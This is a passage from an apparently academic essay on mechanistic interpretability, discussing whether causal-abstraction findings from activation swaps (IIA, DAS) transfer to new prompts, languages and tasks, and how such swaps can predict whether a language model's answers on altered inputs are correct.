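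Research with a different method suggests that small differences between inputs do add up. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) looked for the circuit a network uses on one version of a task and tested whether it also accounted for the network's behaviour on another version. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first item in a list scored 0.93 on those questions, where 1 matches the full network, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth item. Circuits for neighbouring positions overlapped much more, and the overlap fell steadily with distance. A chain of similar neighbours can therefore connect two positions that the network handles quite differently.

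Even if swapping internal states works between prompts with prices in dollars and euros, and between prompts with prices in euros and lira, it may still fail between dollars and lira. Researchers have to test that pair directly or have another reason to expect the swap to work.

Li and colleagues also discard information by treating a pair like K and M, which exchanges in only one direction, as unjoined. Such pairs may be common. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of task versions and found that circuits transferred both ways in 43 pairs, only one way in 86 and neither way in 7. One-way transfer could mean that one mechanism includes the other, in which case a finding about the simpler one might carry over to part of the more complex one. Pîslar and colleagues keep some of this information by giving a one-way success half the weight of a two-way success.

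Groups that overlap can still be useful for prediction. Khalidi treats projectibility as a relation between two predicates, so one input could belong to different groups for different findings. A more serious problem is that the groups depend on the high-level model. If the model's only variable is the answer, and that variable is aligned with the network's final state, every input falls into one group. If the variable is position or language instead, the same inputs divide differently.

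Pîslar and colleagues use this dependence by assigning different inputs to different high-level models, which leaves fewer inputs unexplained than any one model would. In one of their tasks, GPT-2 evaluated logical formulas containing "and", "or" and "not". None of the non-trivial models they compared covered more than about half the inputs with perfect IIA, but some combinations covered 75 or 88 per cent. When they lowered the required IIA to 0.8, each model covered all the inputs by itself, and the divisions between groups disappeared. The claim that certain inputs form a mechanism kind is therefore incomplete without the high-level model, the alignment and the threshold. Craver's objection about the choice of detail applies here too, because researchers can adjust all three.

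Rai and colleagues group inputs by which connections contribute most to the answer, without first proposing a high-level model of what the network computes. This approach still requires choosing how finely to define the network's components. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that prompts for a single task cluster mostly by sentence template, that the clusters are sharper when the researchers define the components more finely, and that the templates that matter differ between models.

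*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues that different components need not mean different mechanisms either. Its control experiment used six models that had learned two deliberately different routes to an answer, copying it from the prompt or recalling it from a memorised table. Circuits transferred well within a route but poorly across routes. They also transferred well between ordinary prompts that differed in how common their words were. Rai and colleagues treat their clusters as hypotheses, which seems right, and swaps are one way to test them.

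### Unseen inputs and new contexts

All three experiments tested their classifiers on new inputs from the same source as the old ones. In the list task, a new prompt still contained ten statements in the same template, with names, containers and liquids from the same pools. This shows that the groups are not accidents of the sample. But it is like testing on more dollar prompts, while the price example requires a prediction about lira.

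The position rule could refer to "position 9" or "the last position", which pick out the same statement in a list of ten, so we cannot distinguish the two versions by swapping internal states on these prompts. In a list of twenty, position 9 is in the middle, where Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the positional mechanism unreliable, while the last position still works. Projecting the rule as the classifier learned it would therefore lead to wrong predictions, much as projecting "grue" would. In this case we can choose the better rule, because the blurring of positions in the middle gives us reason to expect that the mechanism depends on distance from the ends.

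Even the better rule has limits. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences between the statements, the pattern changed little at first. With 10,000 tokens of filler (tokens are the short pieces into which a model cuts text), positional information had almost vanished from the first half of the list, except for the first statement. It remained stronger in the second half, so the group of "edge" inputs was no longer symmetrical.

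The balance of mechanisms also varies between networks. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, measured it in 22 models and found that it depends on how a model receives information about word order. Position was the most common of the three mechanisms in models that supply this information the same way at every layer, including Gemma-2, but one of the other two was always more common in models that supply it differently between layers, including the newer Gemma-4.

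Those models differ in many other respects, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared small models with the same size and training settings. Restricting word-order information to the layers that attend only to nearby text roughly halved the ratio of positional to other retrieval, from 0.30 to 0.14. They did not sort inputs into exchangeable groups, but a positional group found in Gemma-2 could well be smaller or have different members in Gemma-4, even if both models answer every question correctly.

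## When swap results hold in new contexts and when they fail

A network that matches its high-level model under every swap on one set of inputs may still fail to match it on another. This is easiest to see in networks small enough to work through by hand.

### A limit that small whole numbers hide

The hand-built same-or-different network reduces its input to two gaps, one for each pair, and answers "yes" if the difference between the gaps is at most 0.99 times their sum. When both pairs differ, "yes" is the right answer. If a is the larger gap and b the smaller, the network gets such an input right only if

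a − b ≤ 0.99(a + b)

Collecting the terms gives 0.01a ≤ 1.99b, or a ≤ 199b, so the network is right as long as the larger gap is at most 199 times the smaller. With gaps of 1000 and 1, it computes 999 − 990.99 = 8.01, which is positive, so it outputs "no" even though both pairs differ.

Suppose we test the network on whole numbers from 0 to 199. Every nonzero gap is then between 1 and 199, so the network answers all 1.6 billion inputs correctly. Every swap of the first pair's units between two of those inputs also gives the predicted result, so IIA is exactly 1. If we also allow 200, some swaps fail, but only about one in a million, so a random sample of a few thousand swaps would almost certainly miss them.

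The limit is on the ratio of the gaps, not their size. Gaps of 1 and 0.004 also produce a wrong answer, so someone who tested small whole numbers could not safely project the result even to small decimals. We could raise the limit to 1,999 by changing 0.99 to 0.999. Changing 0.99 to 1 would remove the limit, but the network would then answer "yes" whenever only one pair matched.

Swaps can reveal this limit even on inputs that the network answers correctly. The network answers (0, 1000, 0, 1000) and (0, 1, 0, 1) correctly because the two gaps in each input are equal. If we copy the values of the first pair's units from the run on the second input into the run on the first, the gaps become 1 and 1000, and the network answers "no" where the high-level model predicts "yes". Swaps combine states from different runs, so they test combinations that the original inputs don't contain. They reveal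 this limit only if the tester includes both large and small gaps.

### Two inputs that always agree

A high-level model can also pass because two features never vary separately in the test. For example, suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. One hidden unit copies x₁ and another copies x₂. The output copies the first hidden unit, so it depends only on x₁.

Suppose the two inputs are equal in every test. Somebody proposes a high-level model in which an input sets an intermediate variable, which sets the output. They correctly align the intermediate variable with the first hidden unit but wrongly align the input with x₂. If we copy the first hidden unit from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 0), the output changes from 0 to 1, as the high-level model predicts. All other swaps of that unit succeed too. But on input (1, 0), the high-level model predicts 0 and the network outputs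 1.

The swaps would have caught a mistake about the hidden unit, since overwriting the second unit changes nothing. They could not catch the mistake about the input, because they test what the intermediate state does, not where it comes from. The same thing could happen in the price task if every test prompt stated the price twice. The claim that the network reads the second mention would then pass the test even if the network read only the first.

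One reply is that every causal model depends on assumptions about its inputs, and no amount of testing removes this dependence. The following construction supports this reply. For any network and any n test inputs, we can attach a number from 1 to n to each input. We can then build a second network that ignores attached numbers up to n and adds 1 to all its results for higher numbers. The two networks agree on every test, including every swap, but disagree on inputs numbered above n. The attached number plays the same role as the date in "grue".

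But the puzzle is also about explanation, which this reply doesn't address. Even if the two inputs were always going to be equal, x₂ would not cause the output.

Another proposal is to attach an explicit input condition to each explanation, in this case "x₁ = x₂". Networks sometimes learn mechanisms that work on nearly every input they receive but fail on inputs designed to break them. An explanation of their typical behaviour can be useful if its conditions are stated. The objection is that the condition makes the predictions correct but not the explanation, which still identifies the wrong input.

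I think the proposal is right for projection, even if it doesn't fix the explanation. Someone who knows the condition will not apply the description to (1, 0), and someone who knows that the ratio must not exceed 199 will not apply the other description to gaps of 1000 and 1. But people can only write down conditions they have noticed. We found the ratio by reading three layers of weights, which nobody can do for a large language model. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes swap tests in similarly limited terms, as evaluations of an invariance across pairs of inputs under a specified family of interventions. To learn about other inputs, researchers have to run the test on them.

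### Moving a fixed alignment to new prompts

The most direct test of this kind is to find an alignment in one context, freeze it, and run swaps with it in another. Wu and colleagues did this with the language model Alpaca in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), using the original version of the price task, on which Alpaca was 85 per cent accurate.

All four high-level models in the comparison solve the task perfectly. The two that check the price against one or both bounds reached an IIA of 0.90 and 0.86, against a baseline of about 0.5 for a random rotation. The other two, one of which used the midpoint between the bounds, reached only about 0.7, against a random baseline of about 0.6.

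The first transfer test took an alignment for the lower-bound check that was found using only the bounds 5.49 and 8.49, and applied it to the bounds 2.51 and 5.51. IIA was 0.94 on the old bounds and 0.95 on the new ones. This is good evidence that the state carries the result of a comparison rather than something about a particular price. But both ranges are three dollars wide, so the test did not check whether the alignment holds for other widths.

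The other tests used the high-level model with both checks. In one, Wu and colleagues added irrelevant text before the question, using twenty openings that GPT-4 wrote. In another, they asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no".

| Prompts | Alpaca's accuracy | Highest IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| With irrelevant openings | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| With "True" and "False" | 0.84 | 0.83 |
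| Only those Alpaca answers wrongly | 0 | 0.71 |

Each IIA in the table is the highest across many layers and positions in the prompt, so similar maxima could come from different places. Wu and colleagues therefore checked whether the same places scored well before and after the change. The correlation was 0.99 for the irrelevant openings and 0.87 for "True" and "False", rising to 0.92 when they left out the top three layers at the last position. The alignment failed mainly there, which suggests that Alpaca had computed the comparison earlier and was by then preparing to output a particular word.

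They take the last row of the table to suggest that, on prompts Alpaca gets wrong, it uses the same mechanism and narrowly misses the right answer. The evidence for this is weaker because there are only two possible answers, so any disturbance that flips a wrong answer makes it right. Some of these swaps may have succeeded for that reason.

### From one kind of sentence to another

The task stayed the same in the Alpaca tests, but other researchers have moved alignments between kinds of sentence that linguists suspect share a structure. In "I know who the man liked", the word "who" is the object of "liked", although it comes earlier. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after "liked" the gap. The same dependency between filler and gap occurs in "It was the boy that the man liked", which otherwise looks different.

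Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested seven filler-gap constructions in Pythia, a family of open language models. They paired sentences that differ in whether they contain a filler. "I know who the man liked" is complete, but "I know that the man liked" needs an object such as "him". They used DAS to find a single direction in the network's activations that carried this difference in one construction, then swapped activations along that direction in the others.

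They did not use IIA. Their score measures how far a swap shifts the network's probabilities from one continuation to the other:

score = log(P(him) / P(full stop)) before the swap + log(P(full stop) / P(him)) after it

A swap with no effect scores zero. With natural logarithms, a score of 8 means the swap changed the odds between the two continuations by a factor of about 3,000. The score can therefore show partial transfer, but it doesn't show how many individual swaps succeeded.

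In single-clause sentences, directions from one set of constructions affected the other constructions significantly more than they affected two controls, at every position. One control was subject-verb agreement, which has no gap. The other used the same labels, "him" and full stop, but had no filler, so a general push towards full stops cannot fully explain the result.

Transfer was weaker between sentences about people and sentences about things, such as those with "who" and those with "what", even within one construction. This is surprising because linguists do not usually think this difference affects sentence structure. Common constructions tended to transfer to rarer ones, but relative clauses, the most common construction, transferred poorly.

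The clearest failure came when the sentence had an extra clause, as in "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". Directions from shorter sentences worked up to "nurse", because longer and shorter sentences look the same until then. Their effect fell at "said", stayed low for the next few words and recovered towards "liked", where the gap appears.

In *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Desai and Nair (2026) repeated part of this experiment on a much smaller network, trained on about as many words as a child hears by age twelve. They compared questions such as "What did the doctor do?" with topicalization, a rare construction that moves the object to the front, as in "The author, the teacher liked".

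| Direction learned from | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalization |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalization | 7.82 | 9.79 |

The scores in the new construction are lower but still substantial. Desai and Nair expected questions to transfer better than topicalization because questions are far more common, but topicalization transferred better. This difference disappeared in versions of the network with more training. In Pythia, topicalization had rarely transferred to anything. The general result that the constructions share something therefore held in both networks, but the finding about which construction transfers best did not.

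### From one language to another

The results are more orderly when the context that varies is language. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) used fifteen languages and four networks to study subject-verb agreement in number, name-pronoun agreement in gender, and filler-gap sentences. Each experiment used a subset of the languages because not every language has every feature (Chinese, for example, has no grammatical number).

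A direction that controlled number in English might control whether an Italian sentence continued with "è" or "sono", the words for "is" and "are". Across all three constructions, directions worked significantly better in other languages than in the controls. One control kept the sentences but replaced the right continuations with unrelated words, such as "dog" and "run". A direction that merely pushed any two words apart could have worked as well with the unrelated words, but these directions did not.

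Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues measured the distance between pairs of languages using a database of grammatical features, and found that transfer was weaker between more distant languages at all nine sentence positions they examined. Language family explained less than one might expect. The amount of training data in a language also explained little of its transfer, though they could check this in only one network and with few languages.

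This result is unusually useful for projection because the distances come from linguists rather than from swaps. To predict whether a direction will work in an untested language, researchers can look up how similar its grammar is before running anything. The explanation remains uncertain, since languages with similar grammars also tend to share word pieces and related words. A particular difference can also matter more than overall similarity. Arabic has a separate form for exactly two things, and Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues point out that this might disrupt a direction that only distinguished singular from plural in English.

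### Months, weekdays and sums

Tasks can share part of a mechanism even when their answers look nothing alike. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?", similar questions about weekdays and hours, and ordinary sums. They found that the network adds six to eight, August's number in the calendar, to get 14 and then converts 14 into February, rather than counting around a circle of twelve months.

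They first ran DAS separately on each task. In all four, the best place to find the inputs was just before the same component of layer 18, and the result appeared just after it. This suggests a shared mechanism, but two tasks could use the same layer for different computations, so they then copied states between tasks.

If the network represents six months after August as 14, copying the state from "6 + 8 =" into any question about months should make it answer "February". Copying states from sums into questions about months, weekdays and hours gave the predicted answer at least 40 per cent of the time for each. For months, the success rate was about as high as the network's accuracy without any swap. Copying a state from a question about months into a sum produced the predicted number over 60 per cent of the time, and never produced a month. The network also distinguished 9 from 21, although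 both lead to September.

The 60 per cent figure includes cases in which the network oddly answered 114 instead of 14, possibly because questions about months never involve sums above a hundred, so the state from such a question carries no information about the hundreds digit. If so, the two tasks share the part of addition that months require, and projecting from months to sums of all sizes would be a mistake.

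The swaps also showed where the network makes some of its mistakes. It answers questions such as "What month is twenty months after October?" badly. But when the researchers took states from month questions it had answered wrongly and copied them into sums, it gave the correct total, such as 30, in 63 per cent of cases. It had often done the addition correctly and then failed to turn the total into a month. A finding about the addition step can therefore carry over from sums to months even when the network gets the month wrong.

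This experiment is slightly less strict than moving a fixed alignment, because each swap used the combined subspaces from both tasks. In a further experiment that comes closer, the researchers used only sums to find patterns that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers, which together identify a number as the hands of a clock identify a time. They then used these patterns to change the network's answers about months, weekdays and hours. For example, changing the total for "four months after March" from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. This worked across the tasks, but only when they made the patterns ten times stronger than normal, so other parts of the state probably also matter. They did not test questions that count backwards, such as "What month is four months before July?", or any other network.

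### Reading successes and failures

A subspace that DAS finds by chance in one context will usually stop working in another. Wu and colleagues showed this with a version of Alpaca's underlying network that had random weights. DAS still found alignments with an IIA as high as 69 per cent, slightly above the 66 per cent expected from always guessing the more common answer. When they applied the alignment to the changed prompts, IIA fell to zero. More generally, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) treats transfer between types of case as a prediction that an overfitted subspace would not be expected to satisfy.

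How much a transfer test rules out depends on how different the new context is. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) objects that earlier work on filler-gap sentences, including Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald's, relied on learned alignments without testing them enough on unfamiliar inputs. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald used different constructions, but every sentence came from a small set of templates with the same sequence of positions. The later study of fifteen languages partly answers the objection by adding tests with new continuations, in which transfer mostly held.

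A low score in a new context may reflect a poor alignment rather than a mechanism's failure to transfer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a search for the digit that a network carries from one column to the next in written arithmetic. On new problems, swaps produced the predicted answer in only 1.6 per cent of cases at one stage of training and 12.5 per cent at another. The rates were similarly low, at 3.1 and 9.4 per cent, on the problems used to choose between alignments. The subspaces took up about half of the available dimensions, so a lack of dimensions does not explain the low rates. Because the search did not find the carrying mechanism, these results cannot show which contexts break it.

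When an alignment that works in one context also works in another, we learn only that the relation is stable across the difference between them. The alignment for Alpaca's price comparison held when prompts opened with irrelevant text and when the bounds changed, but neither test changed the currency.

When alignments failed in a new context, they tended to break at the point where that context required different processing, and to hold before it. With "True" and "False", that point was the last few layers. With an extra clause, it was the verb that introduced the clause, and with months it was the conversion from a total to a name. If this pattern is general, researchers can ask which step of a mechanism a new context affects, and trust the earlier steps more than the later ones. The difference between "who" and "what" is a reason not to rely on this too heavily, since the usual account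 of those sentences gives no reason to expect that difference to matter.

### Agreement across a set of environments

All these experiments test a few hand-picked contexts. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2026) instead builds a range of contexts into the definition of abstraction. It uses causal models in which each variable depends partly on random background factors, and it calls the probability distribution of those factors an *environment*.

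Earlier definitions take one of two extremes. An exact abstraction has to hold in one fixed environment, and a uniform abstraction has to hold in every possible one. The first promises nothing about new conditions, and nobody could collect enough data to learn the second. Felekis and colleagues require agreement over a chosen set A of environments and a chosen set I of interventions. With N for the detailed model, and H, τ and ω as in the definition of causal abstraction, the condition is

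τ(Dist(Nᵢ, e)) = Dist(H_ω(i), e) for every i in I and every e in A

Here e fixes the background factors for both models, and "Dist" is the resulting probability distribution over their variables. This condition modifies the earlier one for causal abstraction by replacing single runs with distributions and adding a second "for every". The earlier condition covered only invariance, and this one also makes stability part of the definition.

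In practice, researchers usually have data from one environment, ê. The method draws a ball of radius ε around it and looks for the translation T whose worst error inside the ball is as small as possible:

minimise over T: the maximum, over e within ε of ê, of the average error across interventions

The distance between two environments is roughly how far probability has to move to turn one into the other. A radius of zero gives the fixed environment, and as the radius grows, the result approaches a uniform abstraction.

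This protection can reduce accuracy on clean data. In two simulations with linear relations, one of them a six-variable model of lung cancer diagnosis, an ordinary method was slightly more accurate than the robust one until the researchers added enough noise. On a set of coloured images of digits with heavy noise, the best ordinary method had an error of 471, and the robust method had an error of 215 with the radius based on the researchers' theory. The error was 48 with a radius about a third as large, which the researchers found by comparing results. On data from battery manufacturing, the robust method was also better on average, but the results varied so much that its advantage is less clear.

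The method requires researchers to supply in advance the causal graph of each model, the interventions to consider, and the map ω that specifies which interventions correspond. They also need to know or estimate the functions that relate the variables, and the method assumes that each variable has its own independent source of noise. Felekis and colleagues report that it tolerates some mistakes in the functions and in ω, but it still needs a starting point for both.

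Researchers know a neural network's graph and functions exactly. But ω depends on which internal states stand for P and Q, and researchers use DAS to try to identify those states. A network with fixed weights also has no noise in its activations, so only the input can vary, and an environment would have to be something like a distribution over prompts.

The guarantee also becomes very weak for large models. Felekis and colleagues prove that the radius needed to cover the true environment shrinks roughly as N^(−1/d), where N is the number of samples and d is the number of variables in the more detailed model. With six variables, halving the radius takes 64 (2⁶) times as much data. One layer of Alpaca has 4,096 activations at each position, so by the same formula halving the radius would take 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ times as much data. Researchers could reduce d by working in a small subspace, but they would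 first have to know which subspace to use.

They would also need a suitable way to measure distance between prompts. By most simple measures, adding an irrelevant opening sentence changes a prompt more than replacing a dollar sign with a lira sign. Yet irrelevant openings made almost no difference to Alpaca, while changing the currency sign lowered accuracy in the later experiments by Huang and colleagues. A ball around the dollar prompts is useful for projection only if prompts that the network processes in the same way lie close together, and transfer experiments are one of the few ways to find out which prompts those are.

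## Predicting whether a model will be right on altered inputs

To test whether an alignment carries over to a new context, researchers need many prompts from that context and their correct answers. Someone relying on a network usually has one prompt and an answer they cannot check. Huang and colleagues, who found that changing the currency sign lowered accuracy, asked whether swaps could help such a person. They used a mechanism located on familiar inputs to predict whether the model's answer to each altered input was right. This is the most direct test so far of whether such a mechanism supports projection.

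Huang and colleagues describe two inferences on a poster about the work. If a model solves a task, it probably does so systematically, which gives researchers a reason to look for a mechanism. If the model then uses the same mechanism on an unfamiliar input, it will probably be right on that input too. Most research on network mechanisms concerns the first inference, while Huang and colleagues' experiment tests the second.

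### Checking a new input with swaps

The first stage uses only familiar inputs that the model answers correctly. Huang and colleagues took high-level models from earlier research and used DAS on 10,000 pairs of these inputs to find the state that represents each important variable. They then kept this alignment fixed.

One of their tasks is to find the name that a sentence does not repeat. In "Ann and Joe were working at the school. Joe decided to give a book to", the answer is Ann. The important variable is the position of the unrepeated name, first or second. Suppose a new prompt has the same form but uses Chinese names. The main method, *counterfactual simulation*, then works as follows:

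1. Run the model on the new prompt, and record its answer and the state that stands for position.
2. Choose k *verified* inputs, which are familiar prompts that the model is known to answer correctly.
3. Run the model on each verified input with the new prompt's state copied in and everything else left alone.
4. Work out what the high-level model predicts in each case. If the new prompt's position value is "first", the model should now output the first name in every verified prompt.
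5. Calculate how often the outputs match these predictions.

With x for the new input, b₁ to b_k for the verified inputs and v for the value of V on x, the score is

score(x) = (1/k) Σ 1[N_{Z←Z(x)}(bᵢ) = H_{V←v}(bᵢ)]

This is the IIA formula with the new input as the only source, so each input gets its own accuracy. If 19 of 20 verified prompts give the predicted name, the score is 0.95. Another version averages the probabilities of the expected words instead of ones and zeros.

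The reason for using many verified inputs is that the answer Y depends on V and also on the background B, which is everything in the state outside the chosen subspace. To isolate the contribution of V, the method averages over backgrounds:

P(Y | V) = Σ_B P(Y | V, B) P(B | V) = average over B of P(Y | V, B)

The second step is valid because the verified inputs are chosen independently of the new one, so V provides no information about B. A copied state could produce the right name by luck in one verified prompt, but is much less likely to do so in all twenty.

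When a high-level model has several variables, the method checks each in turn. In the price task, the verified prompt has to be one where the variable affects the answer. For example, to find out what the copied state for P carries, we need a verified price below its upper bound, because otherwise the answer is "no" whatever P is.

*Value probing* takes less compute because it needs no swaps after the first stage. It trains a linear classifier on the verified inputs to read the value of V from the aligned subspace. For a new input, the score is the probability the classifier assigns to the most likely value. A state halfway between "first" and "second" gets a low score, which the method treats as a sign that the answer may be wrong.

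### Five tasks and ten alterations

The experiments mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with about eight billion weights. Besides the tasks involving names and prices, the model had to name the country a city is in, answer multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, and follow an instruction not to discuss Harry Potter when asked which book a passage came from. Huang and colleagues altered the prompts for each task in two ways that should not affect how to solve it, and chose alterations that lowered accuracy.

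They compared their methods with two older ones. A *confidence score* is based on the probability the model gives to its own output. A *correctness probe* is a linear classifier trained on the model's internal states from right and wrong answers, so unlike counterfactual simulation, it needs examples of the model's mistakes.

Success was measured by *AUC-ROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. For example, if three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.3, the right answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so AUC-ROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

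The table shows results for seven of the ten alterations. For confidence, it gives the best of the four versions tested.

| Task and alteration | Model's accuracy (%) | Confidence | Probe at end of prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: lira sign | 96 → 91 | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Names: Chinese names | 98 → 83 | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Countries: template in another language | 90 → 86 | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
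| Countries: different example cities | 90 → 78 | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple choice: distracting option | 65 → 55 | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter: longer passage | 97 → 96 | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter: reworded question | 97 → 92 | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation is ahead in six of these seven rows. Huang and colleagues report that it was best in eight of the ten settings, with an average improvement of 13.84 per cent over earlier methods. A stricter comparison uses the best older method for each row, as if we had known in advance which to choose. Counterfactual simulation then averages 0.88 across the seven rows, against 0.80 for the older methods, a gain of about 10 per cent.

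For Chinese names, counterfactual simulation ranked right answers above wrong ones almost perfectly, while ranking by confidence did so about three times in four. However, the prompts' endings changed as well as their language. The familiar prompts ended with the start of a sentence for the model to complete with the name, and the altered ones ended with "Answer:".

Counterfactual simulation had a much smaller advantage on familiar inputs. It scored 0.999 on names, against 0.935 for confidence, and 0.924 on countries, against 0.895 for the ordinary probe. The ordinary probe did better on prices, at 0.955 against 0.907, and on Harry Potter, at 0.940 against 0.919. On multiple-choice questions, confidence scored 0.810, the ordinary probe 0.804 and counterfactual simulation 0.785. Value probing's scores on altered inputs varied widely, from 0.611 for Chinese names to 0.870 for prompts with typos.

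In a further experiment with the country task, the causal method became useful when a change to the prompt made the model much less accurate. The prompt includes an example city and its country, and Huang and colleagues varied which country the examples came from. With Vietnamese cities, accuracy fell by only one point, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both scored about 0.93. With cities in Suriname, accuracy fell from 90 to 72 per cent, and the score for confidence fell to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931. (The main table repeats the scores for Suriname but gives the accuracy as 78.)

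The causal method reads a different part of the network from the probe and also uses it differently, so these comparisons can't separate the two effects. Huang and colleagues separate them by training the ordinary correctness probe on the causal variable instead of the end of the prompt. The two locations differ in the tasks about prices, names and countries, and the probe improved under all six alterations of those tasks. Its score rose from 0.607 to 0.806 with Chinese names, and from 0.444, which is worse than guessing, to 0.665 with reworded name questions. So the location found by swaps helps even a method that predicts without swaps.

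Huang and colleagues conclude that only features the model uses can reliably signal its behaviour. The probe results support a weaker claim, that these features are a good place to look for such signals. The evidence also comes mostly from one network. Huang and colleagues ran counterfactual simulation on two other Llama models, where it scored 0.89 and 0.88, but only for countries and only on familiar inputs.

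### Deciding membership one prompt at a time

Huang and colleagues' method can be read as a test of membership in a mechanism kind, although they do not discuss kinds. The verified inputs are known members, and the score measures how well a new input's state can replace theirs. We project correctness to the new input only if the score is high. Two prompts in lira can therefore get different predictions, and we do not have to decide beforehand whether "lira prompts" are a kind.

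This helps with the third premise of the argument from invariance, that a new case differs from the old ones only within the tested range. In the spring example, we have to judge from background knowledge whether an extension is too large. With a network, we can examine the new case itself before we trust the answer. But this requires running the network on the actual prompt, so we cannot use the method to predict how the network will handle a currency for which we have no prompts.

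The test also avoids the mistake illustrated by emeroses, even though it selects inputs by their swap results. It projects correctness, which depends on the right answer to the new prompt, and it does not use that answer if it takes the value v from the model's own output.

Huang and colleagues allow v to come from either the model's output or the input. If we can work out v from the input, we can often work out the right answer too. For example, if we can see which name is unrepeated, we don't need to predict whether the model will find it. The method is therefore most useful in practice when v comes from the model's own answer, but it can then miss an important type of error, in which the network computes correctly on a misread input. Suppose the bounds are 5 and 10 and the network misreads a price of 12 as 7. It correctly compares 7 with the bounds, sets P and Q to "true" and answers "yes".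 When we copy those states into verified prompts, they behave exactly as "true" should, so the wrong answer gets a perfect score.

Multiple-choice questions have the same problem to a greater degree. Their high-level model contains only the position of the chosen option, so swaps can show whether the network has selected an option and can turn it into a letter, but not whether it did the algebra correctly. Huang and colleagues also attribute the lack of advantage on this task to the incomplete high-level model.

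The dright network, which outputs "yes" for every prompt in another currency, shows a different limit. Suppose it compares lira prices with their bounds correctly but does not use the result. For a price of 12, copying the state for Q into the verified prompts gives "no". The network's answer is "yes", so the method rightly treats that answer as unreliable. For a price of 7, copying the state gives "yes", which matches the network's answer, so the method accepts it. This answer is right, but the network did not get it from the comparison. Counterfactual simulation copies states only from the new input into the verified ones. To find out whether the network uses the comparison on the lira prompt, we would also have to copy states from the verified inputs into the new one, as the stricter criterion for a shared mechanism requires.

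A network can also reach the right answer through a mechanism that the high-level model leaves out. Language models often do this for items in the middle of a long list. A test for the position variable could give such an input a low score, so a low score is a reason to check the answer but only weak evidence that it is wrong.

The choice of alterations limits the result too. Huang and colleagues deliberately kept the task the same and used prices between 0 and 20 in both currencies. The experiment therefore supports projection from dollars to lira for small numbers, but it did not test larger prices such as 45,000 lira. It also concerned only correctness. A high score has not been shown to predict other things someone might want to project across a mechanism kind, such as which typos cause errors or whether further training would damage the mechanism.

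### A later test on computer code

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, adapted both methods to programming. Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b wrote programs and then judged whether each was correct, answering only "yes" or "no". The models were mediocre judges, so it would be useful to know when to trust them. Campos and colleagues used DAS to find a six-dimensional subspace that controlled the verdict, and copied each new state into 16 verified inputs.

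They then trained the predictors on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested them on programs in another. The table gives the average AUC-ROC for predicting whether the verdict was right.

| Method | Qwen, same language | Qwen, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
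| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
| Value probing | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

For Qwen, this matches the main finding of Huang and colleagues. The probe and the causal methods predict equally well on familiar programs, but the causal methods' predictions worsen much less in a new language. Value probing beat the best non-causal method for each pair of languages by 0.042 on average, with a margin of error of 0.021. For gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly ahead.

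Neither causal method transferred reliably between two sets of programming problems, one of algorithmic puzzles and one of practical tasks that use existing software libraries. When Campos and colleagues trained on the puzzles and tested on the practical tasks, both methods scored below 0.5 for Qwen, while confidence scored 0.552. In the other direction, the causal methods scored 0.680 and 0.695, close to 0.669 for confidence. Changing the programming language keeps the problem the same, but moving from puzzles to library calls may change the knowledge needed to judge a program. The failure fits the view that the causal methods work best when an alteration does not change the mechanism's task, though the success in one direction is harder to explain.

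Campos and colleagues also found that, for Qwen, counterfactual simulation and value probing did equally well in new languages, although counterfactual simulation requires 16 extra runs for each program. The choice of subspace did matter, since random subspaces of the same size scored only 0.48 to 0.61, against 0.70 to 0.75 for the one DAS found. In the original experiments, value probing was much weaker than counterfactual simulation on several tasks. One possible reason for the difference is that the variable in the code experiment is the verdict itself, so the network has little left to do after computing it. In other tasks, the network may compute a variable clearly and then fail to use it. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that simple classifiers could recover the right result of a sum with over 90 per cent accuracy even when the model's output was wrong.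 Value probing would miss such an error if it found the right value clearly represented, but counterfactual simulation could detect the conflict between that value and the model's answer.

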